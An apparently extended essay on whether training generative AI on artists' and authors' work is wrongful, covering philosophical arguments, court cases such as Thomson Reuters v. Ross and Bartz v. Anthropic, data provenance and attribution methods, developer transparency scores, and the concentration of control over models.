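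Goetze also objects to who gains and who loses from image generators. Locke let people take from the common stock only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Copying a drawing uses nothing up, so Goetze turns to John Rawls, who held that inequalities in goods such as income and opportunity are just only if they benefit the worst off. Image generators take work from artists, many of whom earn little, and enrich companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Royalties wouldn't restore the lost opportunities, because a generator works too fast for people to compete with it. Ignoring artists' wishes on this scale also undermines their self-respect, and Rawls counted the social basis of self-respect among the goods that a just society shares fairly.

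This complaint about generators is serious, but it doesn't depend on how developers got the pictures. If a company trained only on licensed photographs and public-domain paintings, and the results were good enough, the same artists would lose the same commissions. Goetze writes that an older type of generator, trained on a smaller set of public-domain or permitted images, would avoid the ethical faults of the current ones. That may be true of a small system that threatens few jobs. For a large licensed system, Goetze would have to say either that it is just, in which case lost income isn't what makes training wrong, or that it is unjust even though its developers stole nothing.

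Finally, Goetze treats generators as part of a history of extraction. Shoshana Zuboff describes a pattern of conquest in which a powerful party seizes a resource, declares a right to it and keeps the profits, while the people who had it face ruin. She finds this pattern in the Spanish conquest of Central America and in Google's conduct on the web. The comparison helps explain why taking from weak people is worse than taking from strong ones. But the conquest was wrong because the inhabitants had a claim to their land, and the dispute is over whether artists have a comparable claim against training.

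### Competition from people and from machines

Shoemaker's "Is AI Art Theft?" (2024) rejects the charge of theft. Shoemaker argues that the law should not treat AI pictures as infringing the copyright of artists whose work was used to train the generator, because the harm generators do to artists isn't morally different from the harm human competitors do.

The paper's example is an imaginary digital artist, David Davidson, who lives on commissions until his fans discover that Midjourney can imitate his style in seconds. He has three complaints. He may lose his living to a cheaper and faster rival. That rival is free-riding on the style and audience he built. And he can no longer control what people make in his style, which may include posters for political causes he detests.

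Shoemaker thinks the first complaint may be fair but has nothing to do with authorship. Weavers lost their living to power looms, and illustrators don't deserve more protection than weavers did. But Midjourney's abilities depend on pictures like Davidson's, whereas nobody built the looms out of the weavers' cloth, and the free-riding complaint is about that difference.

Shoemaker answers by comparing copyrights with patents. An inventor has to show that an invention is new, useful and not obvious, and only 55.8 percent of American applications filed between 1996 and 2005 led to a patent. In return, the owner can stop others from making, using or selling the invention. Copyright comes automatically with any original work, but it mainly forbids copying. If it covered every valuable use, an artist would need a licence from everyone who had influenced her. Struggling artists would then probably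 pay the dominant sellers of art and media far more than they received.

A right against AI training alone would avoid that result, but Shoemaker calls it ad hoc. Human artists also need earlier art and don't pay for it, so free-riding gives no reason to restrict only machines. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting, 2025) proposes such a right and justifies it by the vast amounts of information AI systems can process. Whether this meets the objection depends on why the amount matters. If it matters because processing so much lets AI systems put people out of work, authors are again in the same position as the weavers.

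The complaint about style draws on Immanuel Kant, who regarded a book as its author's speech and thought that a pirate publisher forces the author to speak. Shoemaker replies that training doesn't show Davidson's pictures to anyone, so it doesn't make him say anything. Someone could wrong Davidson by using a generator to impersonate him, but a forger can do the same by hand.

Much of this assumes that a finished generator contains no copies of the pictures. Shoemaker imagines a visitor to the Louvre who records the heights, materials, curves and shadows of the sculptures, notes which features go together, and sells the notebook to a sculptor. The notebook contains no copy of any sculpture. The comparison is imperfect because some models memorise some pictures. It also leaves out the copies that developers make for training. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that these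 copies can infringe copyright unless an exception applies. A closer parallel would be a visitor who took a plaster cast of every sculpture, measured the casts in a workshop and then wrote the notebook. Shoemaker's answer is that no audience ever sees the casts. That is a good answer to Kant's worry about forced speech, but not to Goetze's view that using a work without consent is disrespectful in itself.

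Shoemaker still accepts that artists may have grounds for complaint. A new human artist can take on only so much work, and makes pictures that older artists can learn from in turn. Shoemaker compares human artists to native plants and AI pictures to an invasive species, which grows in the same soil but may destroy the ecosystem. Goetze and Shoemaker therefore agree that generators may leave artists with an unfairly small share. Goetze counts this as part of what makes training theft, while Shoemaker treats it as a separate social problem and would rather see much more public money for the arts.

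### Freedom of thought and the gallery

James McIntyre's "The Right to Restrict AI Training" (2026) concedes much to Shoemaker. According to Bozenhard, McIntyre defines learning as extracting patterns from information, which both the art student and the model do, and doubts that any difference in how they learn would matter morally.

Not everyone accepts describing models in human terms. Smit, a jurist and historian at Leiden University, traces the main copyright disputes about AI to a handful of metaphors, many of which use human terms such as "learn", "know" or "memorize" for models. *Professor advocates for intellectual property rights in world of AI* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Adam Moore, whose 2026 book defends intellectual property, as writing that AI systems "don't understand the meaning of what is generated". He may be right, but a system's lack of understanding doesn't give authors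 a claim. For example, a program that counts the commas in a novel understands nothing, but it doesn't wrong the novelist.

McIntyre looks instead at the learner's rights. Suppose authors have a broad right, like a patent, to block unauthorised uses of their work, including learning from it. When a person wants to learn, her freedom of thought usually outweighs the author's right. A model has no moral status and therefore no freedom of thought, so nothing outweighs the author's right and the developer needs permission. This would answer the charge of being ad hoc, because authors would hold the same right against everyone, and only human learners would have a freedom that could outweigh it.

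But people train models, and people do have freedom of thought. Perault (2026), in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, argues that anyone who can access information legally should be free to read it, analyse it and build on it, and that restrictions on AI training threaten this freedom. He writes for a16z, which invests in AI companies. His argument is convincing when applied to a linguist who uses a program to study a thousand novels, since the program helps her to think, but less so when applied to a company whose staff will never look at the drawings it trains a model on. McIntyre's account of authorship leads to a more basic doubt about whether authors have such a broad right at all.

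McIntyre's preferred argument does not depend on authors having a right to control learning from their work. An art gallery can forbid photography because it owns the rooms, while still letting visitors look at the pictures and learn as much as they like from them. Similarly, a website's owner can admit human readers and block crawlers that gather training data.

The distinction is harder to apply online. A visitor can see a painting without a camera, but a browser has to copy a drawing to display it. giovanh (2025), in *Why training AI can't be IP theft*, observes that the ability to train on a work can't be separated mechanically from the ability to view it, although the law could separate the two rights. A website's rule must therefore refer to the purpose of the copying as well as the machine that does it. Like robots.txt, the rule also binds only visitors to the site, so it doesn't bind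 a developer who finds the drawing in an old archive.

Bozenhard's main objection is that the right belongs to the site's owner, who often isn't the artist. McIntyre had anticipated this and replied that artists can negotiate with site owners and sometimes have considerable leverage. A few famous artists do, but the rest depend on galleries and platforms for their audience, and a platform may be training models itself. Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to opt out. The illustrator would hold the right if she ran her own website, but if she used a portfolio site, the company running it would hold the right and could use it to sell access to her drawings.

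Novelists who publish in print or as e-books may have no website to control. *Don't train your model on my novel* reports that a sizeable minority of recent books carry a notice like Penguin Random House's. These notices are closer to a refusal by the author than the gallery rule is, but they probably have no legal force.

### Who answers for the borrowing

Bozenhard proposes starting from the fact that the student is a person and the model isn't. People who draw on other people's work are responsible for how they do it, which Bozenhard calls "inspirational responsibility". It has a moral side, which includes giving credit and respecting other creators' interests, and an aesthetic side, which concerns whether the borrower made something worthwhile. James Joyce deserves praise for what he did with Homer's *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*. A plagiarist deserves blame, and a fan fiction writer who adds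 nothing interesting to the original might deserve a different kind of blame.

This responsibility extends to learning that leads to no new work. Someone might have to explain why she was reading a book of misogynistic jokes, but nobody would ask a model to justify having extracted patterns from it. Bozenhard argues that creative life depends on people being answerable in this way, and that concern for attribution, originality and trust among colleagues would weaken without it. This gives a reason to restrict model training but not students' learning.

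The obvious difficulty is that developers are persons too. They choose the sources, filter the files and decide whether to honour refusals, and they can give or fail to give reasons for these choices. Bozenhard mentions this briefly and replies that so many people might share responsibility that the problem would become an abundance of it. That is an odd reason to leave developers out of the account. Hundreds of people work on a film, and its producer can still answer for a plagiarised script. Like a generative model, a camera can't answer for what it produces, so people hold the photographer responsible.

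Inspirational responsibility may still count against some training, though for a different reason from Bozenhard's. A student can say why she studied a particular painting and what she took from it. A developer with five billion pictures can defend a general policy, but usually can't say why it included a particular drawing or what the model gained from it. A developer who selected a few thousand works could explain both much better. On this view, careless collection would be wrong whether a person or a machine does the learning. The illustrator would not yet have a right to refuse, and Bozenhard acknowledges that the property right still has to be worked out.

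### A student and a model study the same 500 paintings

Suppose a living painter shows 500 paintings on her own website, which forbids AI crawlers. A student spends a year studying them. A hobbyist collects the same 500 pictures with a crawler and uses them to adapt an image generator previously trained only on licensed work, since 500 pictures are far too few to train a good one from scratch. Neither asks the painter for permission. At first, each produces twenty pictures, sells none, and imitates no particular painting.

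The accounts disagree even in this case. Goetze's appeal to shared expectations counts against only the hobbyist, but the wrong is small because nobody has lost income and no powerful company has extracted anything. Shoemaker would find no wrong in either case. On McIntyre's gallery argument, the difference is that the hobbyist broke the website's rule and the student didn't. Bozenhard would distinguish the student from the model, but the hobbyist can explain why they chose these 500 paintings as well as the student can.

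The table changes one feature at a time for both the student and the model. None of the four philosophers discusses this case, so the entries are what their arguments imply.

| Account | A million pictures, all unsold | The pictures win the painter's clients | The pictures closely imitate hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goetze | Little changes | Worse, especially if a rich company gains | Style theft, by either |
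| Shoemaker | No wrong | A hardship but not theft, from either | Wrong only if they copy a work or pass as hers |
| McIntyre's gallery argument | Nothing changes | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |
| Bozenhard | Harder for anyone to answer for each picture | The student may have to justify herself | The student may deserve blame |

The volume of output matters little by itself. A million generated pictures on a hard disk do the painter no harm, so people who object to the scale of AI probably object mostly to its effect on the market. If the hobbyist had trained on five billion pictures instead of 500, the free-riding complaint would be weaker, because the painter's share in the result would be smaller. But the hobbyist would also have ignored the wishes of far more people, which is why Goetze links mass scraping to a loss of self-respect.

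Shoemaker's comparison of the model's market effect with that of human rivals holds for a single painter. If the student is fast enough to take all of this painter's clients, the painter is as badly off as if the model had taken them. The comparison doesn't hold for painters in general, as Shoemaker's own image of the invasive plant suggests, because one student can't take everyone's clients at once. Ten thousand students might, however. Such a glut of art graduates would be bad for painters, but it wouldn't be theft.

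A student who makes near-copies of the paintings is open to the same criticism as a model that does so. American copyright law treats the finished picture similarly. According to *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, an output infringes only if it is "substantially similar" to protected parts of a work. Most generated outputs are not similar enough to infringe.

### Market competition in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

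American courts decide whether unauthorised copying is excused as fair use by weighing several factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit gave the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

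Editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in court opinions. Ross Intelligence built a rival search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from opinions. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how Ross trained it on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The memo writers used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes to frame the questions, and the trial court held that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 of those headnotes.

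Ross's product only returned passages from judges' opinions, which nobody owns. It was not generative AI, and its users never saw the headnotes. The court still held that the use was unfair, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross had advertised against Westlaw at comparable prices, that its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and that some law firms had switched. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court's description of training as an "intermediate step" that made the use "minimally transformative at best".

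The court considered competition when deciding whether to excuse copying that Ross had already done, not as a wrong in itself. If Ross had paid lawyers to write all the questions straight from the opinions, Thomson Reuters might have lost the same customers with no ground for complaint. This fits Shoemaker's view that losing business to a rival isn't theft. But the court also held Ross liable for copies that no customer saw, whereas Shoemaker thinks that copies made only for training don't wrong an author.

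The result doesn't fit Goetze's concern for the worse off. A large established company that owned the copyright in its editors' work won against a start-up that is now defunct. Protecting an existing market helps whoever already sells in it, whether a struggling illustrator or a dominant publisher.

The trial court had gone further and also counted the harm to a potential market for Thomson Reuters's material as AI training data. Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw headnotes to train AI legal search competitor is not fair* explains that Ross lost on this point because it failed to show that no such market existed. The reasoning is partly circular, since developers have little reason to buy licences unless they need permission, and the court had to decide whether they do. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, criticised the trial judge for ranking market effect above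 the other factors, but allowed that the finding on market effect might be reasonable here because Ross had set out to replace Westlaw.

Commentators disagree about how far the decision reaches. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, published *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), while *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. In 2025 two federal trial judges had found the training of generative models highly transformative, and the law professor Edward Lee (2025) endorsed that conclusion in testimony to the US Senate. A chatbot trained on a novel and used to translate letters serves a very different purpose from the novel, but a generator trained on Rutkowski's paintings and used to sell cheap fantasy scenes to his clients is much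 closer to Ross.

### The downloader of a pirated film

Each account of why training is or isn't wrong also has implications for someone who downloads a recent film over BitTorrent and watches it at home. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey pointed out in *Fair Learning* (2021) that a person who copied as many songs as the developers of MuseNet, a music generator, would face serious consequences, as the founders of Napster did. American courts had usually been more lenient when machines read the copies. A moral account of training shouldn't adopt or reverse this leniency without a reason.

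Goetze's argument from labour applies to the downloader. The film-makers own the film for the same reason that the illustrator owns her drawings, and the downloader uses it without their consent. This is theft by Goetze's definition, even though the studio still has the film. Studios don't release films expecting strangers to share them for free, so the appeal to shared expectations doesn't excuse the downloader either. But the downloader is usually poorer than the studio and makes no profit, so Goetze's other two objections, to unfair distribution and to extraction, hardly apply.

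Shoemaker's argument counts more against the downloader than against the AI company. It limits copyright to copying, and the downloader has copied the whole film and, on BitTorrent, is also distributing it. The anarchist on Lemmy defended sharing books and condemned generators, but Shoemaker's reasoning supports nearly the opposite position.

McIntyre's appeal to freedom of thought would protect the downloader's freedom to learn from the film and discuss it. That freedom can hardly include a right to a free copy, because then nobody could charge for a book. The gallery argument counts against whoever smuggled a camera into the cinema, but not against the downloader, who was never there. A developer who downloads a dataset that someone else scraped is in much the same position. McIntyre would have to excuse both the downloader and the developer, or add a rule against using copies that other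 people made improperly.

Bozenhard treats the downloader as a person who can give reasons, good or bad, for watching the film without paying. A student with no money might say that she couldn't otherwise have seen it, while a wealthy viewer would have a weaker justification. Developers can give reasons too, so the comparison depends on how good the reasons are.

Someone who accepts the pirated film but rejects AI training therefore can't base the objection on authors' ownership of their work, since both acts override it. Goetze's concern with who gains and who loses supports the objection better, but it doesn't distinguish file sharing from AI. It would be a reason against downloading a film whose director is still paying off the debts from making it, but would give little reason to object to a hobbyist training a free model on Disney's old cartoons.

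## Data provenance and credit

The argument's second premise is that generative AI hides or destroys the provenance of the work it uses. Complaints about provenance often conflate four independent questions: whether anyone knows where the copy came from, whether the developer obtained it lawfully, whether the author permitted the use, and whether the author's name is still attached.

| Work in a training set | Origin known | Lawfully obtained | Permission | Author named |
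|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Middlemarch*, from an archive of public-domain books | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| A recent novel from a shadow library | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The same novel, bought in a shop and scanned | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A stock photograph whose licence waives credit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A manuscript stolen from a publisher, whose author welcomes training | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
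| A reposted drawing with the signature cropped off | No | Unclear | Unknown | No |

Critics of AI care about different columns of the table. The anarchist on Lemmy objected to the missing names but not to the missing permission. SourceHut objects that developers ignore licence terms. A known origin matters partly because the other three facts depend on it in practice. Nobody can check a drawing's licence, or credit the person who made it, without knowing where it came from.

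### How the record disappears

Much of the record of a work's origin is lost before training begins. Suppose a fan reposts one of the illustrator's fifty drawings without her name, a blogger copies it from there, and a crawler finds the blog. The resulting dataset lists the blog's address and the blogger's caption. A second team filters that dataset for attractive pictures, and a third mixes the filtered version with several others. A developer that trains a model on the result can truthfully name its dataset without knowing that the illustrator exists.

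Licences go missing in the same way. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, the group behind *Consent in Crisis*, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators and compared the original terms with those shown on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70 percent of the datasets, and the error rate was above 50 percent. A developer who relied on those labels would often have broken the terms while trying to follow them. Other losses may be deliberate. Authors who sued Meta accused it of removing copyright notices from books before training on them.

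Training removes most of the remaining information about sources, because the model's weights hold no list of them. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) explains the difficulty using the mathematical idea of a non-injective function, which can give the same output for different inputs. For example, 5 + 7 and 4 + 8 both give 12, so you can't tell from the 12 alone which sum produced it. Nor can you tell from a generated sentence alone which of many possible texts led to it. Developers also train new models on the output of older ones, so a complete record would have to go back through several models, often belonging to different companies.

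### What researchers can recover

Some of the record can be kept or rebuilt, at three levels of detail.

The coarsest form of provenance record documents a whole dataset. In "Datasheets for Datasets" (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with answers to standard questions, just as electronic components come with datasheets. The questions cover who made the dataset and why, what it contains, how the data was collected, whether the people concerned consented, and how others may use it. A datasheet is easy to write during collection but very hard to write afterwards. The illustrator could learn from one that a dataset drew on her portfolio site, but she couldn't use it to link her work to any picture that a model later generated.

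Text matching starts from a model's output and searches for the same wording in existing text. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training data as well as its weights, released a tool called OLMoTrace. It finds long stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and displays the documents that contain them within seconds. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has a similar feature that compares suggestions with public code and lists the matching projects and their licences, which helps programmers who want to respect copyleft. GitHub reports matches for fewer than one suggestion in a hundred.

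A match between a model's output and a training document doesn't prove that the model learned the text from that document. If a proverb appears in ten thousand documents, the tool can't show which of them the model learned it from, and the OLMoTrace paper warns users not to read a match as a cause. Paraphrases produce no match. The method also requires the training data, so only the developer can use it on a closed model. It works best when a model repeats a long passage by one author, which is also when the author has the strongest complaint.

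Influence estimates try to supply the missing cause. The ideal test would be to retrain the model without one example and measure how much less likely a particular output became. Nobody could afford to repeat that for billions of examples, so researchers approximate it. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted a formula from statistics in "Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" (2017). For a language model, the influence of a training text *z* on an output *y* is roughly:

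influence(z, y) ≈ ∇log p(y)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇log p(z)

Here p(y) and p(z) are the probabilities that the finished model gives to the two texts. The symbol ∇ is the direction in which to shift the weights to make a text more likely, and ᵀ shows how to multiply the two directions. H describes how sharply the training error rises as the weights move away from their final values, so its inverse amplifies shifts that barely raise the error on the rest of the training data. The score is positive if the shift that makes *z* more likely also makes *y* more likely, which means that training on *z* made *y* more likely.

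Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied a version of this to models with up to 52 billion weights in "Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" (2023). In small models, the most influential training passages tended to share words with the output. In larger ones they more often shared a theme, sometimes in another language, so text matching would have missed them. But the formula assumes that training has converged and that small changes have small, regular effects, and large networks meet those conditions only roughly. The formula also undervalues near-copies. If a dataset contains ten copies of a drawing, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each scores close to zero even if the ten together mattered a great deal.

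Even perfect estimates of influence wouldn't settle who deserves credit. A grammar exercise might do more to make a sentence likely than the novel whose plot the sentence retells, yet a reader would credit the novelist. Credit goes to distinctive contributions, and influence scores don't measure distinctiveness. A developer that kept good records could tell the illustrator whether it had used her drawing, but nobody can yet say reliably which generated pictures owe something to it. The doctoral student on Lemmy could fairly reply that a metal band can't say reliably which of its songs owe something to a given record either. But the band can at least name the records it learned from, and a developer could do the equivalent by publishing a list of its sources.

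### What developers disclose

Few developers publish such a list. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their leading models. The average score was 41, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had made several indicators stricter.

Twelve indicators concern how a company acquired its data, including which public datasets it used, how a website can refuse its crawler, and what it paid for licensed material. Another five concern the data's size, its mix of languages and subjects, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether someone else could reproduce it. The companies scored as follows.

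| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral and xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

IBM received full marks, so a company can disclose all this and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may demand such disclosure. Wan and colleagues think that lawsuits discourage other developers from doing the same, since naming sources gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. If so, enforcing authors' rights over copying has made it harder for authors to learn who copied their work.

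Releasing a model's weights doesn't solve the problem. Stanford CRFM, which helped create the Foundation Model Transparency Index, reports in its summary *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that the five open-weight developers scored better as a group than the eight closed ones. But three of the five, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, were in the bottom half. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

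The scores measure only disclosure, so a company could earn points by openly describing scraping that artists had forbidden. Even a perfect score would leave the illustrator's question unanswered, because the researchers asked only for the five largest sources of each kind and generally gave the point to a company that explained that a contract prevented disclosure.

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission, in its template, asks developers to name the large public datasets they used and the top 10 percent of web domains by amount of material scraped. For licensed data, they need only confirm that they have made licensing deals. If the illustrator had posted her drawings on a large portfolio site, she might learn from the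 summary that the developer had scraped the site, but not whether her drawings survived the filtering. If she had posted them on her own small site, the summary would probably omit it.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. Developers must post a summary of their datasets that gives the sources or owners, a rough number of items, whether copyright covers any of them, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it would expose trade secrets. Neither law makes a developer tell an author whether a particular work was used in training. Another Californian bill, AB 412, would address that gap.

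### Shadow libraries and *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Because developers disclose so little, much of what outsiders know about their training data comes from journalists and lawsuits. In 2023 Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic* identified the titles in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta and other developers had used for training. Court filings later showed that Meta, one of the world's largest companies, had also used BitTorrent, a decentralised technology, to download books from shadow libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in June 2025 that Meta's training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, mainly because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence that it harmed the market for their books. He did not rule on their claim that Meta had uploaded pieces of books to other BitTorrent users while downloading them.

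The other major case ended in a payment. In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections, chiefly Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

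Judge William Alsup treated these acts separately in his June 2025 ruling. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) quotes the main passages. He found training on the books "exceedingly transformative" and so fair use, comparing the models to "any reader aspiring to be a writer". The plaintiffs had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books. He found that scanning the printed books was also fair use, because each scan replaced a copy that Anthropic had paid for and then destroyed, and the company had not shared the scans with outsiders. But he ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies, which it had kept even after deciding not to train on them. He added that buying a book later would not cancel liability for having pirated it.

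Alsup made his ruling depend on only one of the four facts, whether Anthropic had obtained the copy lawfully. Under his ruling, a company can buy one second-hand paperback and scan it without the author's permission, and the author earns nothing from the sale. This is a strange moral distinction if the complaint is about consent or credit, because neither the paperback's author nor the pirated file's author gave permission. It makes more sense as a rule that developers should pay for their materials as other readers do. Advocate General Szpunar's bar on pirated sources is harsher, since it would make the training itself unlawful.

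Alsup then let the authors sue on behalf of everyone whose books were in the two collections. Deliberate infringement carries damages of up to $150,000 a work, so Anthropic risked losing far more than it could easily pay, and the two sides agreed to settle in August 2025. Alsup provisionally approved the deal that September. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) notes that he retired before the case ended. His successor, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

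Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Anthropic pays $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 listed works before costs. That is four times the $750 that courts most often award for infringing a work. By April 2026 owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the works, and only 350 had validly opted out. They give up claims about Anthropic's past copying of their books, but keep any claims about Claude's outputs and about anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Taking the money therefore does not license future training. It is not retrospective consent either, because accepting compensation for a past act does not mean agreeing to it.

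The list is much shorter than the seven million downloads, partly because of duplicates and partly because the settlement covers only books that have a standard identifying number and were registered with the US Copyright Office in time. *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), from Writer Beware, a site that warns authors about bad deals, quotes a writer who lost payment on three books because the publisher had never registered them. The same publisher takes half the payment for two others, since authors and publishers split the money equally by default while their contract lasts. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and stands to receive about $21 million. In *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026), some authors interviewed called the payment small compensation for the continuing threat from AI.

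The lawyers requested $187.5 million in fees, and the judge awarded about $101.5 million. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that two law firms have appealed because the order left them out of those fees. Writer Beware lists two more appeals, one by another firm and one by a class member who objects, among other things, to the exclusion of unregistered books. Despite the appeals, the administrator scheduled a first round of payments for the week of 23 November 2026, according to the official site, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. That round covers about 70 percent of each award, and the rest is to follow Anthropic's last payment into the fund. On 28 November, Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, written for a small technology site, that authors were receiving $2,203.56 per work.

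The settlement also provides evidence about the claim, made in the debate over consent, that developers could never find the owners of everything they use. The administrator delivered notices to people connected with 99.5 percent of the listed books. Its estimated costs were about $15 million, or roughly $31 a book, about one percent of what each book earned. For published books, the difficulty of finding owners is therefore a weak excuse for not asking. But these were the easiest works to trace, because the list included only registered books with identifying numbers. A reposted drawing would cost far more to trace than it could earn.

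Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm in AI supply chains: recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. Anthropic's settlement with authors is mostly reparation. Anthropic must also destroy its pirated files, but it does not have to change or withdraw any model, and the settlement will not add authors' names to Claude's answers. Authors can now look up their books on a public list of what Anthropic took, which exists only because three authors sued.

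### Whether a bad origin taints later use

Some defenders of AI accept that developers took material wrongfully but deny that this is a reason to avoid the resulting tools. They argue that the internet grew out of a military network designed to survive nuclear war, that satellite navigation began as a way to aim bombs, and that smartphones may contain parts made by slave labour. On this view, someone who uses all of these has no good reason to refuse to use a chatbot because of some copied text.

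The claim about the internet is disputed. A research agency in the US Department of Defense funded its forerunner, the ARPANET, but Bob Taylor, who started the project in 1966, wanted researchers at distant sites to share expensive computers. "A Brief History of the Internet" (1997), written by several of the network's builders, dismisses as a false rumour the story that the ARPANET was designed to withstand nuclear war, and traces it to a separate study of communications by the RAND Corporation. Stephen Lukasik, who directed the agency in the early 1970s, wrote in "Why the Arpanet Was Built" (2011) that the agency did have military command and the control of nuclear forces in mind. Both accounts could be true, since the engineers' aims may have differed from the Pentagon's reasons for funding them.

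The example of GPS, which the American military built, does little to support the argument. A person can object to what the Pentagon wanted GPS for without thinking that it took the system from anyone, since its engineers were paid employees. AI developers are accused of taking something from identifiable people, who may still have a claim to part of the proceeds.

The case of Henrietta Lacks is a closer parallel. In 1951 doctors in Baltimore took cells from her tumour without asking her. The cells kept multiplying, laboratories worldwide used them, and they helped researchers develop the polio vaccine. For years the public knew her by a false name, Helen Lane. Hardly anyone thinks parents should refuse the vaccine for their children for that reason. Yet when her estate sued Thermo Fisher Scientific in 2021 for profiting from the cells, many people thought the company owed her family something.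 The company settled in 2023.

Philosophers disagree about what people owe when they benefit from someone else's wrongdoing. In "Preferential Hiring and Compensation" (1975), Robert Fullinwider imagines a man whose neighbour has ordered a new driveway. An enemy of the neighbour secretly changes the address, and the workmen pave the man's driveway while he is away. Fullinwider thinks the enemy, not the man, owes the neighbour compensation. Daniel Butt argues in "On Benefiting from Injustice" (2007) that innocent beneficiaries can still have duties to the victims. He holds that someone who sincerely condemns an injustice should want to undo its effects, and so can't consistently insist on keeping what they gained from it.

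A developer that pirated books can't use Fullinwider's defence, because it committed the wrong, like the enemy who changed the address. A teacher who uses a chatbot to plan lessons is more like the man with the new driveway, except that he was away and she chose the product, perhaps after reading about the lawsuits. Butt's argument would give her some duty towards the authors, although her share of the benefit from any one book is tiny. She could fulfil that duty by supporting a compensation scheme, and the argument does not require her to stop using the chatbot.

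Her subscription may also fund more copying. This is a separate objection, about encouraging future wrongs, and the comparison with the internet is weakest here. Sending an email today doesn't encourage a return to the Cold War, but buying a model from a developer that still takes work without permission gives it a reason to continue. The objection is weaker if the developer has changed how it gets its data, but a customer can find that out only if the developer discloses its sources.

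Eduard Pernkopf's atlas of anatomy contains exceptionally precise drawings, and its illustrators worked in Vienna under the Nazis, partly from the bodies of executed prisoners. Rabbi Joseph Polak's "Vienna Protocol" (2017) permits surgeons to consult the atlas to save a patient if they disclose its origins. The wrong done to authors whose work is used to train generative AI is not remotely comparable, but the same condition could apply to lesser wrongs. People cannot meet it when they use a model whose developer hides its sources.

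## Centralised control of models

The argument's third premise is that generative AI is centrally controlled, meaning that one or a few parties decide how to build it, who may use it and on what terms. This premise doesn't depend on the ones about consent and data provenance, because a developer could license every work it trained on, publish the full list, and still cut off any customer it chose.

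Control of a model involves several powers, and one company rarely holds them all. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) argues that the number of models is a poor guide to concentration, because competing models may depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier. The table separates five layers.

| Layer | What its holder can decide | Who holds it in late 2026 |
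|---|---|---|
| Data | What a model learns | Anyone can copy the open web, but Google and Meta also have private stores, and chatbot developers have their users' conversations |
| Chips and data centres | Who can train a large model | Nvidia designs the most widely used chips, and a few American companies own much of the capacity |
| Weights | Who can run, study or alter a model | The developer of a closed model, or anyone with a copy of an open-weight one |
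| Terms of access | Who may use a service, where and for what | The developer, and any cloud company that resells the model |
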